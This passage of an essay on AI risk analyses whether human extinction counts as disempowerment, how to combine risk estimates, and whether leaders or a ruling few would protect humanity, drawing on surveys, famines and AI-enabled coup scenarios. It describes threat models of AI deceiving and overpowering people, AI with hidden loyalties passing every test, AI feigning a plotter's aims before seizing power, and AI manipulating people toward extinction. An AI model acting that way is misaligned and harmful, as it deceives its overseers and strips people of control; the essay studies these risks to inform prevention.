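which requires *q* to be above about 92%. If an uncaring AI would cause extinction only 10% of the time, *q* has to be above only 56%. The right value depends on whether developers can make AI care, and also on how people lose their influence. A deliberate handover, after long testing, to an AI that people had good reason to trust would have a much higher *q* than a takeover by AI that had already deceived and overpowered them.

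## Whether extinction is itself a loss of influence

Bales's second claim is that people who died out would also lose their influence. This is true by definition if humanity counts as disempowered whenever it is permanently unable to determine its own future. Extinction is then one form of disempowerment, because people who don't exist can't determine anything, and survival without influence is another. Chimpanzees are in roughly the second position now, because people decide how much forest they keep and chimpanzees have almost no effect on those decisions.

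Bales himself is more cautious, writing that "nonexistence typically precludes influence". The word "typically" allows for exceptions, and one might be a plan that AI systems carry out after the last person has died. Whether it is one depends on what counts as influence and who counts as human. The answer affects how to add up the risks from AI and which arguments apply to which risk.

### Lacking influence and losing it

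Bales says that humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Extinction trivially meets this condition if it is taken literally, because there would be no humans to have influence. But disempowerment seems to require that humans lose influence, not just that they lack it. There were no humans in the Jurassic period either, and nobody would say that humanity was disempowered then.

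Bales also describes disenfranchisement as losing "whatever influence we would otherwise have". A loss needs somebody who loses, and it is doubtful that the dead can lose anything. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. By the same reasoning, extinction would disempower nobody, because people would keep their influence until it happened and nobody would exist afterwards to lack it.

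Philosophers who think death can be harmful mostly say that it deprives people of the good things a longer life would have brought, according to *Death's Distinctive Harm*. On this view, whose best-known defender is Thomas Nagel, death is bad compared with a longer life, and the dead person doesn't have to be in a bad condition. Extinction could deprive humanity of influence in the same way. If humanity would otherwise have governed itself for another million years, extinction deprives it of a million years of influence.

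Human extinction would not always involve a further loss of influence. If AI systems had already permanently taken over every important decision, people would have no influence left to lose when they died out.

It may also seem unclear when the loss takes place. The philosopher Steven Luper separates the question of when it is true that something harms a person from the question of when the person is harmed. It will always be true that stubbing a toe was bad for its owner, but it is bad for them only while it hurts. Similarly, it could always be true that extinction deprived humanity of its influence, even if dead people never suffer from powerlessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) discusses a related puzzle about how Socrates can be dead now, when he no longer exists to be in any condition. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg answers that "Socrates is dead" means roughly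 that Socrates died before now. "Humanity is disempowered in 2500" could likewise mean that people lost their influence before 2500.

Epicurus shows at most that extinction leaves nobody worse off. This is no good reason to deny that extinction ends human influence, because people can lose influence without being worse off, as a judge might by retiring.

It is harder to say whose influence extinction takes away. If humanity survived for another million years, nearly all of its influence over that time would belong to people who are not yet born. Extinction takes nothing from them, because they never exist. The last generation loses only the influence it would have had during the rest of its life. The remainder counts as a loss only if humanity is treated as a group that continues while its members change, just as a chess club that closes loses its vote in the national federation, including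 the votes that future members would have cast. This seems a natural way to think of humanity, but someone who believes that only individuals can lose things would think the loss of influence much smaller.

### Influence in a year and influence over it

One kind of power Bales discusses, citing the political theorist Peter Morriss among others, is the capacity to do a broad range of things. People can have a capacity without using it. A sleeping president still has the power to veto bills, but a dead president doesn't, and an extinct humanity would have no power of this kind either.

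People can still affect events after they die, though. Someone who plants an oak influences how a street looks 200 years later, but has no power there by then. Similarly, people alive in 2100 could influence events in 2500 even if humanity died out in 2200 and nobody was left to have influence in 2500. Bales's possible exception concerns influence over later events, while the broader definition of disempowerment concerns what people can still determine, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

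Having an effect on later events is not enough to count as influence over them. Otherwise every AI takeover would be an example of human influence, since people built the AI. In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) come close to accepting that kind of influence. They suggest that a superintelligence that replaced humanity would be a "super-successor", because it would incorporate much of what people have been and done. In a reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler doubts that such an AI would have the qualities people would want in a successor. He mentions an AI that gives everybody cancer to find a cure as quickly as possible. People would have set the goal of finding a cure, and so helped to cause the result, but they would not have directed it. A plan gives its makers influence only if events go roughly as they intended, and do so because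 they intended it.

### Plans that outlive their makers

People can use a will to influence events after they die. A woman can leave her house to a niece, who will get it even if the rest of the family objects. But this works only because living people enforce wills, and the woman could do nothing if the courts stopped recognising them after her death.

The same is true of constitutions. The United States elects its president for four years because of a document that a small group of men wrote in 1787. Those men have had enormous influence over later events, but Americans have amended the document 27 times, and they could change the length of the president's term if enough of them wanted to. The old rule still holds partly because living people have left it alone.

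After human extinction, only AI systems would be left to enforce a human plan. If they were able to drop the plan, it would last only as long as they chose to follow it. The planners would have more influence over the future if the systems' design prevented them from departing from the plan, but then nobody could correct the planners' mistakes.

How much influence people had also depends on what happens to their plans later. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* describes Mrs White, whose main interest in life was her business. The philosopher George Pitcher held that, roughly, an event harms someone if it is contrary to their important desires or interests. On his view, if the business fails after Mrs White's death, the failure harms Mrs White as she was when alive. Joel Feinberg defended a similar view. The article dismisses Pitcher's definition of harm as "false and useless",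 but his idea seems more convincing when applied to influence. If Mrs White's successors follow her plans for 50 years, she had more influence over the business than if they abandon those plans as soon as she dies.

An AI could similarly follow humanity's plan for a century after extinction and then abandon it. Extinction would stop people from making new decisions, and the AI would later undo their old ones. These are separate losses, much like the harm of dying and the harm people may suffer from events after their death. *Posthumous harms* gives broken deathbed promises and overturned projects as examples of the second kind of harm, and notes that many philosophers think either both kinds exist or neither does. Either loss of influence, however, can occur without the other, since an AI could overturn living people's plans or keep following humanity's plans after extinction.

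### A plan that nobody can change

The strongest case for Bales's exception is one in which people instruct machines to turn barren planets into forests, then die out, and the machines follow those instructions exactly for ten million years. The forests exist because people wanted them, and the machines would have made oceans instead if people had asked for them.

Even so, the planners would lack much of what influence normally involves. Sienicki and Sienicki describe meaningful human agency as a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The planners would have shaped the objectives in advance, but once dead they couldn't challenge decisions or revise the arrangements. Lavazza and Vilaça make a similar point about preparing for a world after humanity, when people would have no chance to modify their choice.

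People would therefore have lost some influence by going extinct, even though the machines obeyed them perfectly. If they had lived, they could have looked at the first hundred forests and decided they wanted something else. Since disenfranchisement is a matter of degree, Bales can say that a plan carried out faithfully would preserve only part of humanity's influence.

The planners' influence would shrink further if the machines met circumstances nobody had foreseen. For example, a disease might kill every tree on a thousand planets, and the machines would have to choose between planting something else and leaving the planets bare. Instructions that left no room for judgement would soon fail, so the planners would have to leave some decisions to the machines.

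Lavazza and Vilaça accept this difficulty in their own proposal to create artificial heirs for a planet that has become uninhabitable for people. In a later reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they write that these heirs would need some freedom to cope with a changing environment, and that the results would be unpredictable. In their original paper, they suggest that an energy shortage could make the heirs aggressive, even if their designers had selected only cooperative traits. They also concede that people can't reasonably expect to truly guide how the new society evolves.

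Suppose that 5% of a plan's remaining instructions stop making sense each century, and that the machines replace them with decisions of their own. After *n* centuries, the share of the original plan still in force is

0.95<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about 60% after 1,000 years and 0.6% after 10,000. The rate is invented, but any steady rate has a similar effect in the end. A plan for the next few decades might preserve a good deal of human influence, while a plan for the galaxy would probably become a plan made by machines.

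The machines could slow this loss by trying to work out what the planners would have wanted, as an executor does when a will is unclear. But they would have to decide which wishes mattered and how to apply them, and no human would be left to correct their mistakes.

### Extinction that people choose

People might also decide to die out. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss anti-natalists, such as the philosopher David Benatar, who think that suffering outweighs the value of any possible life and that humanity should therefore bring itself to an end. If everyone agreed and stopped having children, the last generation would have made one of the most consequential decisions in human history, but human influence would still end when its members died.

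People who choose to give up influence still lose it, but nobody has imposed the loss on them. Carlsmith limits his argument to the "unintentional" disempowerment of humanity, meaning disempowerment that people did not choose. He allows that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, as long as people do so on purpose and understand what they are doing. He is discussing shared power, but the distinction between chosen and unchosen loss also applies to extinction. Someone can object to AI taking control from people without objecting to people giving it up.

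In practice, the choice to stop having children would probably not be unanimous. If a majority prevented everyone from having children, the minority would lose control over one of the most important decisions in their lives. They would lose influence to other people before anyone lost it through extinction.

A choice to die out might also not really be humanity's own. Bales points out that AI systems could direct civilisation indirectly, by shaping what people believe and want. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. An AI that wanted the Earth to itself could spend a century persuading people that children were a burden. Every couple would be doing as they wished, but humanity would die out as the AI intended. If the AI had used honest arguments, the decision might still be people's own. If it had manipulated them, their extinction would be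 better evidence of the AI's influence than of their own.

### Uploaded minds and artificial heirs

Some futures without living human bodies might still contain people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories of what people are. If they are human animals, a person dies when the animal does, and a digital copy is somebody else. If memories and other psychological features make someone the same person over time, an uploaded mind could be the person whose brain it came from. Humanity as a biological species could then disappear while the same individuals continued to run civilisation. Erler calls this "benign" human extinction, as opposed to the "malignant" kind, in which the individuals disappear too.

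Lavazza and Vilaça's heirs would have a weaker connection to living people. The proposal takes its inspiration from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to impersonate her sick daughter. An AI would learn from a person's behaviour and from a large store of memories recorded as stories, images and sounds, rather than copy the person's brain. Since it seems unlikely that anyone could build billions of such robots, Lavazza and Vilaça would use a machine-learning algorithm to choose whom to replicate and which traits all the heirs should share.

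These robots might not be conscious. Erler accepts that, on some disputed assumptions, a person could survive as an unconscious AI and so, paradoxically, "survive human extinction", but he is not persuaded by those assumptions. He also doubts that such a life would be worth much, since few people would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even if they achieved extraordinary things in their sleep. His doubt about the value of the heirs' existence matters less to the question of influence, because an unconscious system could presumably still run a government.

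If the heirs are not the people they imitate, they are more like children. Parents influence their children by bringing them up, but the children make their own decisions. Some writers would still count the heirs' actions as humanity's. Carlsmith notes that Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that people create. In that sense, humanity could keep its influence after the last *Homo sapiens* had died.

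But anyone who uses the wider sense of "humanity" to judge influence has to use it to judge extinction too. If the heirs are part of humanity, humanity has not died out, and if they are not, their influence is not human influence, though it may be part of what humans leave behind. Heirs therefore don't provide a clear case of an extinct humanity that still has influence. They seem to only if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens* when we ask who has died and includes the robots when we ask who is in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that anyone who counts successors has to define what continuity with humanity requires and revise the classification of outcomes to match.

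In one unusual case, human influence might stop and start again. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that the heirs could restart life from its chemical components, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms towards beings similar to humans. If actual human beings were eventually born, people would have been absent for a while, but not extinct in the sense of having nobody born afterwards. The heirs would decide whether people regained any influence.

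Erler also questions whether people should prepare for a world after humanity, since the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of artificial heirs might stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering with their plan. Erler replies that AI able to do that should also be able to stop the superintelligence from killing everyone. He accepts that planning for the worst can still be sensible, like buying insurance. But such a plan would mostly protect what people leave behind, not their ability to make further decisions.

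### Counting the same future twice

These definitions matter when people add up risks. The earlier example of 1,000 equally likely futures divides as follows:

| What happens | Number of futures |
|---|---|
| People keep their influence and survive | 760 |
| People lose their influence and survive | 150 |
| People lose their influence and later die out | 50 |
| People keep their influence until they die out | 40 |

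People die out in 90 of these futures, so the risk of extinction is 9%. If extinction counts as a form of disempowerment, the risk of disempowerment is 24%, because the last three rows all qualify. The risk of extinction or disempowerment is then also 24%. Adding the two figures would give 33%, because it would count the 90 extinctions twice.

The figures also overlap if disempowerment includes only people who lose their influence while still alive. Its probability is then 20%, and the general rule for any two events, *A* and *B*, is

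*P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A* and *B*).

Here that is 20% + 9% − 5%, which is again 24%. Someone who knew the two risks but not their overlap could say only that the combined risk was between 20% and 29%.

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, treat extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human agency as separate endpoints that can overlap. They count some cases of extinction as loss of agency, and treat the disempowerment of people who survive as a distinct form of it. They also warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint. In their example, people have a 91% chance of avoiding extinction and a 76% chance of avoiding disempowerment in the broad sense. Multiplying these gives 69%, but the chance of avoiding both is 76%, because avoiding disempowerment in that sense already includes avoiding extinction. Estimates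 also cannot be combined directly if they cover different periods or define the endpoints differently.

The choice of definition also changes the risk of extinction given disempowerment, even though the futures themselves are the same. The risk is 25% if disempowerment includes only people who lose their influence while still alive. If the definition is broadened to count extinction itself as disempowerment, 90 of the 240 futures with disempowerment end in extinction, or 37.5%. The risk of extinction without disempowerment is then zero by definition, so only the narrow definition can be used to ask whether losing influence makes extinction more likely.

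Carlsmith's estimate shows why this matters when reading published figures. He multiplies the probabilities of five steps that end with misaligned AI permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 ≈ 5.4%.

Carlsmith then gives a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe, which brings his overall estimate to about 5%. In 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. These are estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, not of extinction specifically. Carlsmith includes extinction, destruction and coercion among the ways AI systems might disempower people, but his total doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each. Survey questions that combine extinction and disempowerment have the same limitation.

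### Which arguments carry over

If extinction is a form of disempowerment, then a good argument that AI will kill everyone is also a good argument that AI will disempower everyone. But someone who shows that people will probably lose control of the economy has not shown that they will die.

An argument that AI will not cause human extinction may not show that people would keep their influence. Vermeer argues that people are too scattered for AI to kill all of them, but that is no reason to think they would keep their influence. The same is true of the argument that an AI could spare people while giving up very little, since people in its shelters would be alive but powerless.

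Yudkowsky frames his arguments around extinction. In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov says that many of them would still be convincing if some AI systems cared just enough about humanity to preserve it in some form. In that case, they would be arguments that disempowerment, rather than extinction, is nearly inevitable. An objection that succeeds only against extinction therefore leaves much of the concern unanswered for anyone who thinks disempowerment is about as bad.

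Nesov observes that people take disempowerment either to imply extinction or to describe a good place to live, and that many already feel both powerless and fine. To them, a future in which AI systems run everything and people live comfortably may not sound like a disaster. Nesov disagrees, because he thinks a good future would give people the resources and freedom to become more than human if they wished, with no permanent limit on how much they could matter. Someone who wants to warn about extinction may lose listeners by speaking of "existential risk", because the phrase also covers futures those listeners would accept.

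The word "doom" causes similar confusion. Two people might both put the chance of doom from AI at 30%, but one may expect a 28% chance that everyone dies and a 2% chance that people survive without influence, while the other expects the reverse. The first has much more reason to build shelters that could keep some people alive, and the second has more reason to make sure that people can still overrule AI systems.

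## Whether people in power protect humanity's survival

The safeguard Bales describes exists only if the people now in charge would not let humanity die out. They may want to prevent extinction because they care about humanity, including strangers and people not yet born, or because they care about themselves and their families. A president deciding whether to start a nuclear war normally has both motives, so we can't tell from decades without such a war how much of the restraint came from each.

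Once a few people can shelter themselves, leaders could survive without protecting everyone else. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that, at worst, the leaders of states and AI companies could stay in a bunker or have their brains scanned during a period of fierce competition, and later control whatever their AI systems had won. He offers this as a reason to doubt that leaders would die or permanently lose their power, but it is less reassuring about the survival of everyone else.

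Suppose a leader could gain something by an act that would kill everyone without a shelter. Let *a* be the probability that concern for humanity is enough to stop the leader, and *b* the probability that self-interest is enough when concern for humanity is not. The chance that the leader holds back is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*b*.

If *a* is 50% and *b* is 80%, the chance that the leader holds back is 90%. If a good shelter cuts *b* to 10%, that chance falls to 55%, and the chance that the leader goes ahead rises from 10% to 45%. These figures are invented, and *a* is hard to measure in people who hold such power. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary people.

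### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They rated how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it at an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers then tested whether people think extinction is much worse than a disaster that humanity survives. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the population, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Parfit thought the second difference was greater but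 expected most people to choose the first, and they did. The answers changed when the researchers altered the question.

| Version of the question | British participants who chose the second difference | American participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
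| People die, and the text points out the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the lost future unless somebody mentions it. A leader who thinks this way has a strong reason to avoid any disaster that kills billions, whether or not a few people survive. They might pay much less attention to a slow population decline that kills nobody, such as one caused by centuries of low birth rates.

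*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports later surveys in which between 66% and 70% of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad. Between 6% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%.

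Participants gave these high estimates, but extinction was not their main concern. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When a different group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in one survey said the risk would have to reach 30% before it deserved to come first. In a further experiment, people first considered a threat to a single city of a million. This lowered that threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but had no measurable effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues.

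Concern about human extinction can rank sixth and still stop somebody from pressing a button that would kill everyone, because refusing takes no resources from other priorities like hospitals. It is less useful against gradual disempowerment, which people can reduce only by giving something up, such as the profits from a new technology.

### What people would accept in a war

People can say in a survey that extinction would be bad without having to give anything up. Questions about nuclear weapons can show what people choose when saving strangers conflicts with something else they want.

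In July 2015, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship and the two countries were at war. The president could invade, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 60% would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians, or 100 for each soldier saved.

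Approval is a weaker test than preference, because people may support a president's decision that they would not have made themselves. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 56% preferred it to the invasion, and 67% did when the bombs were conventional, Sagan and Valentino report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*. The number of victims made some difference, since more people preferred the invasion when the strike would kill two million, according to Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. But when Sagan and Valentino added the option of a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a purely spiritual figure, 40.3% still preferred to kill 100,000 people, and only 41.1% chose the deal. Preble sees this as a sign of a desire for revenge, since the strike was no longer needed to end the war.

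But when the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst surveyed Americans about nuclear strikes in general, 83% said it should never be legal to launch another one on a populated area. The two results are compatible, because people often support a rule and then make an exception when following it would mean the deaths of their own soldiers. The exception matters more when judging a safeguard, because a leader would presumably consider such a strike only under severe pressure.

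The answers to both surveys suggest that concern for distant people can quickly give way to concern for one's own side. But neither survey is about extinction, and nobody who approved of bombing Iran expected to die as a result, so the answers are weak evidence about self-interest.

Officials appear to be more cautious than voters about using nuclear weapons. In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran parallel experiments with the American public and with military officers and strategists, and found the officers and strategists significantly more reluctant to use the weapons. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, answered more like the officers. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) found a similar gap between British members of parliament and citizens. Political Violence at a Glance's *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear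 Weapons* reports that large majorities opposed nuclear use in all four scenarios, and that elites were even more opposed than the public.

Voters may also have limited influence over such a decision. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) describes an experiment in which public opinion affected the views of British government officials but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British members of parliament. If restraint comes mainly from officers and officials, replacing them would remove more of the protection than ignoring voters would. However, officers have good reason to sound responsible when they answer a questionnaire, so their answers may overstate their restraint.

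### The false alarm of 1983

One night in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, though he was not certain it was one. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov later explained that a real attack would be unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, and that he did not fully trust the new satellites. These are mostly reasons to think the warning was wrong, so the incident is better evidence for the value of human judgement than for the value of human concern. Still, someone who dreaded a war would probably look harder for signs of an error. Petrov's own life was also at risk, since he was in a bunker near Moscow. Nobody knows what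 his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, and they might have doubted it too.

The case does show that a leader's decision can depend on people far below the leader. A warning has to pass through several people on its way up, and an order has to pass through several on its way down. Any of these people may hesitate, but advanced AI could remove them from the process.

### Rule by a few people

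*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. A ruler with such AI would no longer need the human helpers that even dictators depend on now.

A head of state might openly order that military AI systems obey him above anyone else. The head of an AI company might build in a secret loyalty to himself, with systems that pass every test and later turn on the government that bought them. Once AI systems design their own successors, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next without any other human knowing. A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Davidson and his co-authors expect that the largest AI company could have enough computing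 power for about 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, so if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI that matches a human expert.

A coup would not require control of the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters stopped other units from intervening.

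The loss of human helpers can be put in numbers. If an order needs the cooperation of *n* people, and each would refuse with probability *p* independently of the others, the order succeeds with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If an order needs all ten people involved to comply, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, it succeeds about 35% of the time. If obedient machines fill all ten positions, it always succeeds. In reality, people's decisions to refuse are not independent. Soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so they tend to refuse together or not at all.

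Such a coup would cause partial disenfranchisement, which could spread and last. If one country had a wide lead in AI, whoever seized power there might go on to dominate other countries. The new rulers could replace even their closest allies with AI and instruct AI systems to pursue the rulers' goals far into the future. Davidson and his co-authors warn that this concentration of power could lead to atrocities. They make no claim about how many people would want to seize power, and they think precautions begun immediately could make the risk very low. For example, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person commanded enough of it to stage a coup.

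Partial disenfranchisement might also become full disenfranchisement. A coup plotter could unwittingly rely on AI systems that only pretended to share the plotter's aims. The coup might succeed at first, but the AI systems might then take power for themselves. Nobody would be left to resist them, because the plotter would already have removed the people who could have resisted a dictator.

### Whether a ruling few would keep humanity alive

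There is good reason to expect that a ruling few would prevent extinction in the strict sense, because they would have motives to keep humans alive that an indifferent AI lacks. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, and most people also want company and want their children to outlive them. Someone who seizes a country presumably wants people to rule over. Obedient AI would protect its owner, and keeping other people alive too would take very little of what the ruler owned.

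A ruler who cares only about their own life protects humanity only until they die, and AI systems that kept following the ruler's instructions after that might have no instructions about anyone else. A sheltered group could also die out because it is too small or because the machines it depends on eventually fail.

Giving power to a single ruler also raises the risk that whoever holds power has unusual views about extinction. In the American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, about 7% of people said that extinction within a century would be good. A ruler chosen at random would have about a 1 in 14 chance of holding that opinion, while a council of nine people chosen at random would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of having a majority who held it. Rulers are not a random sample, and very few of the people who gave that answer would act on it. But a ruler with an automated army who did want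 to end humanity would not need the great deal of help that such a person would need today.

Humanity's survival also doesn't guarantee that most people survive. If a ruling group kept 10,000 people alive and let everyone else die, humanity would not be extinct and might recover, but only one person in 800,000 would have survived.

Some critics therefore object to treating misaligned AI as the main danger. They argue that AI that works exactly as its owners intend may kill everybody except the owners, so the average person could die whether or not AI escapes control. They conclude that ordinary people are wrong to accept the risks of AI in the hope of sharing its benefits. The probability of extinction doesn't measure this danger. Suppose that rule by a few people leaves most of humanity alive 80% of the time, ends with 10,000 survivors 19% of the time, and ends in extinction 1% of the time.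 An ordinary person's chance of being killed is then about 20%, even though the probability of extinction is only 1%. The experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggest that most people would care more about the 20% chance of being killed.

The critics still need to explain why the owners would kill everyone else. The owners would gain little by killing billions of people who posed no threat, and even a selfish person may dislike the idea. Neglect seems more likely, for the reasons behind the intelligence curse. War between several small groups, each with its own automated army and bunkers, also seems more likely, and it could kill most people without any group intending it.

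### Famine and mass killing

Famines offer some evidence about what happens to people whose rulers don't answer to them. The economist Amartya Sen argued, most famously in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people in India under British rule, but the country has had nothing comparable since independence. Sen puts the death toll of China's 1958–61 famine at around 30 million, though other estimates are much lower or higher. He argues that elections and a free press give a government a strong incentive to prevent famine, while China's leaders faced no opposition and received false reports of good harvests from their own officials.

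Sen's claim depends partly on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy, and wealth may explain some of the pattern, since democracies are richer on average. Democracies also tolerate deaths that happen gradually. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in the 1980s that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Voters and newspapers are good at forcing governments to respond to a visible emergency, so they will probably help more against a sudden disaster than a gradual one.

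The political scientist R. J. Rummel made a similar argument about deliberate killing. In his 1994 book *Death by Government*, he estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He attributed about 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian states and about two million to democracies. The totals are very uncertain because Rummel combined published estimates of uneven quality. Many historians think his figure of roughly 62 million for the Soviet Union is far too high. Even with lower totals, the gap between totalitarian states and democracies would probably still be large. But civil war, for example, can lead to both tyranny and mass killing, so unaccountable power may not explain the whole gap.

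Neither China's famine nor the Khmer Rouge came close to wiping out a population. The famine killed about 5% of China's people. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, killed perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the population, among the highest shares for any modern government. They still needed the survivors to grow rice, and their rule ended when Vietnam invaded. A world ruler with an automated economy would not need farmers and would have no neighbours who could invade.

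AI could also remove a motive for killing. Tyrants have often murdered people they suspected of plotting against them, and a ruler nobody could overthrow would have less to fear. The historical record therefore doesn't show whether an AI-backed dictator would be more murderous than earlier ones. It better supports the more modest claim that people without a vote or a free press are less safe from their rulers. However, the nuclear surveys suggest that voters who would punish a government for starving them may still approve of it bombing another country.

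### Technologists who expect or welcome successors

If a few people gained control of powerful AI, they might well be from the technology industry. Some people in that industry have said things that raise doubts about whether they want humanity to survive.

The best-known example is an interview with the investor Peter Thiel, published by the New York Times in June 2025. The columnist Ross Douthat asked him about people who hope that AI will create a successor species or merge with human minds. Heer (2025) quotes the exchange in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*. Douthat suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said that he didn't know, and added that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked directly whether the human race should survive. Thiel said yes, and that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems". He then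 spoke of his hope that technology would overcome death.

The exchange is weak evidence for Heer's conclusion that Thiel and other billionaires are sick of the human species. Thiel answered yes, and since he hopes to live forever, he may have hesitated because he wants people to change a great deal, not because he wants them to disappear. Still, it is striking that he found the question difficult.

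In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed today's humans. He said that nobody governs the world as a whole, so nobody can prevent this. He also said that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and then build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to feel proud of this and said they could choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring.

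Sutton accepted that succession could turn out well or badly, and he agreed that any change should be voluntary. He did not say that people should die. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a talk in which he went further and said that people should not resist the rise of AI and that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes him as a distinguished advocate for a group that the writer David A. Price calls the "cheerful apocalyptics". Its members think people should let advanced AI loose, even if it surpasses humanity.

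People also express such views in private. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 about a man at a conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the world after AI surpassed them. Another influential person told Sun that he was more interested in what AI systems would do in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun doesn't think most people in AI companies agree with them. Since she doesn't name her sources, nobody else can check how much power they have.

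A developer who sees AI systems as humanity's children might welcome them as successors without being willing to kill for that outcome. But such a developer might not regard human extinction as a disaster that decision-makers ought to prevent, and so their concern would do little to protect against it.

Sutton also said that most people already have little say in what happens, including who controls nuclear weapons. If he is right, most people have less influence to lose than the word "disenfranchisement" suggests, and they already depend on the good sense of a small number of leaders.

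### What the public and AI developers want

The people building AI are more optimistic about it than the public. In a Pew Research Center study published in April 2025, 56% of American AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. About half of the adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. But majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

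The public and the people who make decisions about AI may also differ on how fast it should develop. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72% of American voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The same year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster, and the rest chose the current speed. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and both polls are old for a subject that changes this quickly. Most of the researchers did not run AI companies, so their answers are only a rough guide to what the decision-makers think.

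Developers have reasons besides optimism to keep building AI. Sun told Qureshi that almost all the researchers she asked had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, because they expected AI to eliminate so many jobs. Some of them think it might kill everyone. They keep building it partly because they hope it will do good, and partly because they think it will arrive whatever they do. Some are also self-interested, like a leader with a place in a bunker, and want to secure their own position in case everyone else ends up in what they call a "permanent underclass".

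Members of the public who disagree have few ways to influence the companies. Factory workers in the twentieth century could often bargain over new machines through their unions, but most office workers have no union. Sun thinks this is why opposition to AI takes the form of protests against data centres, and occasionally violence.

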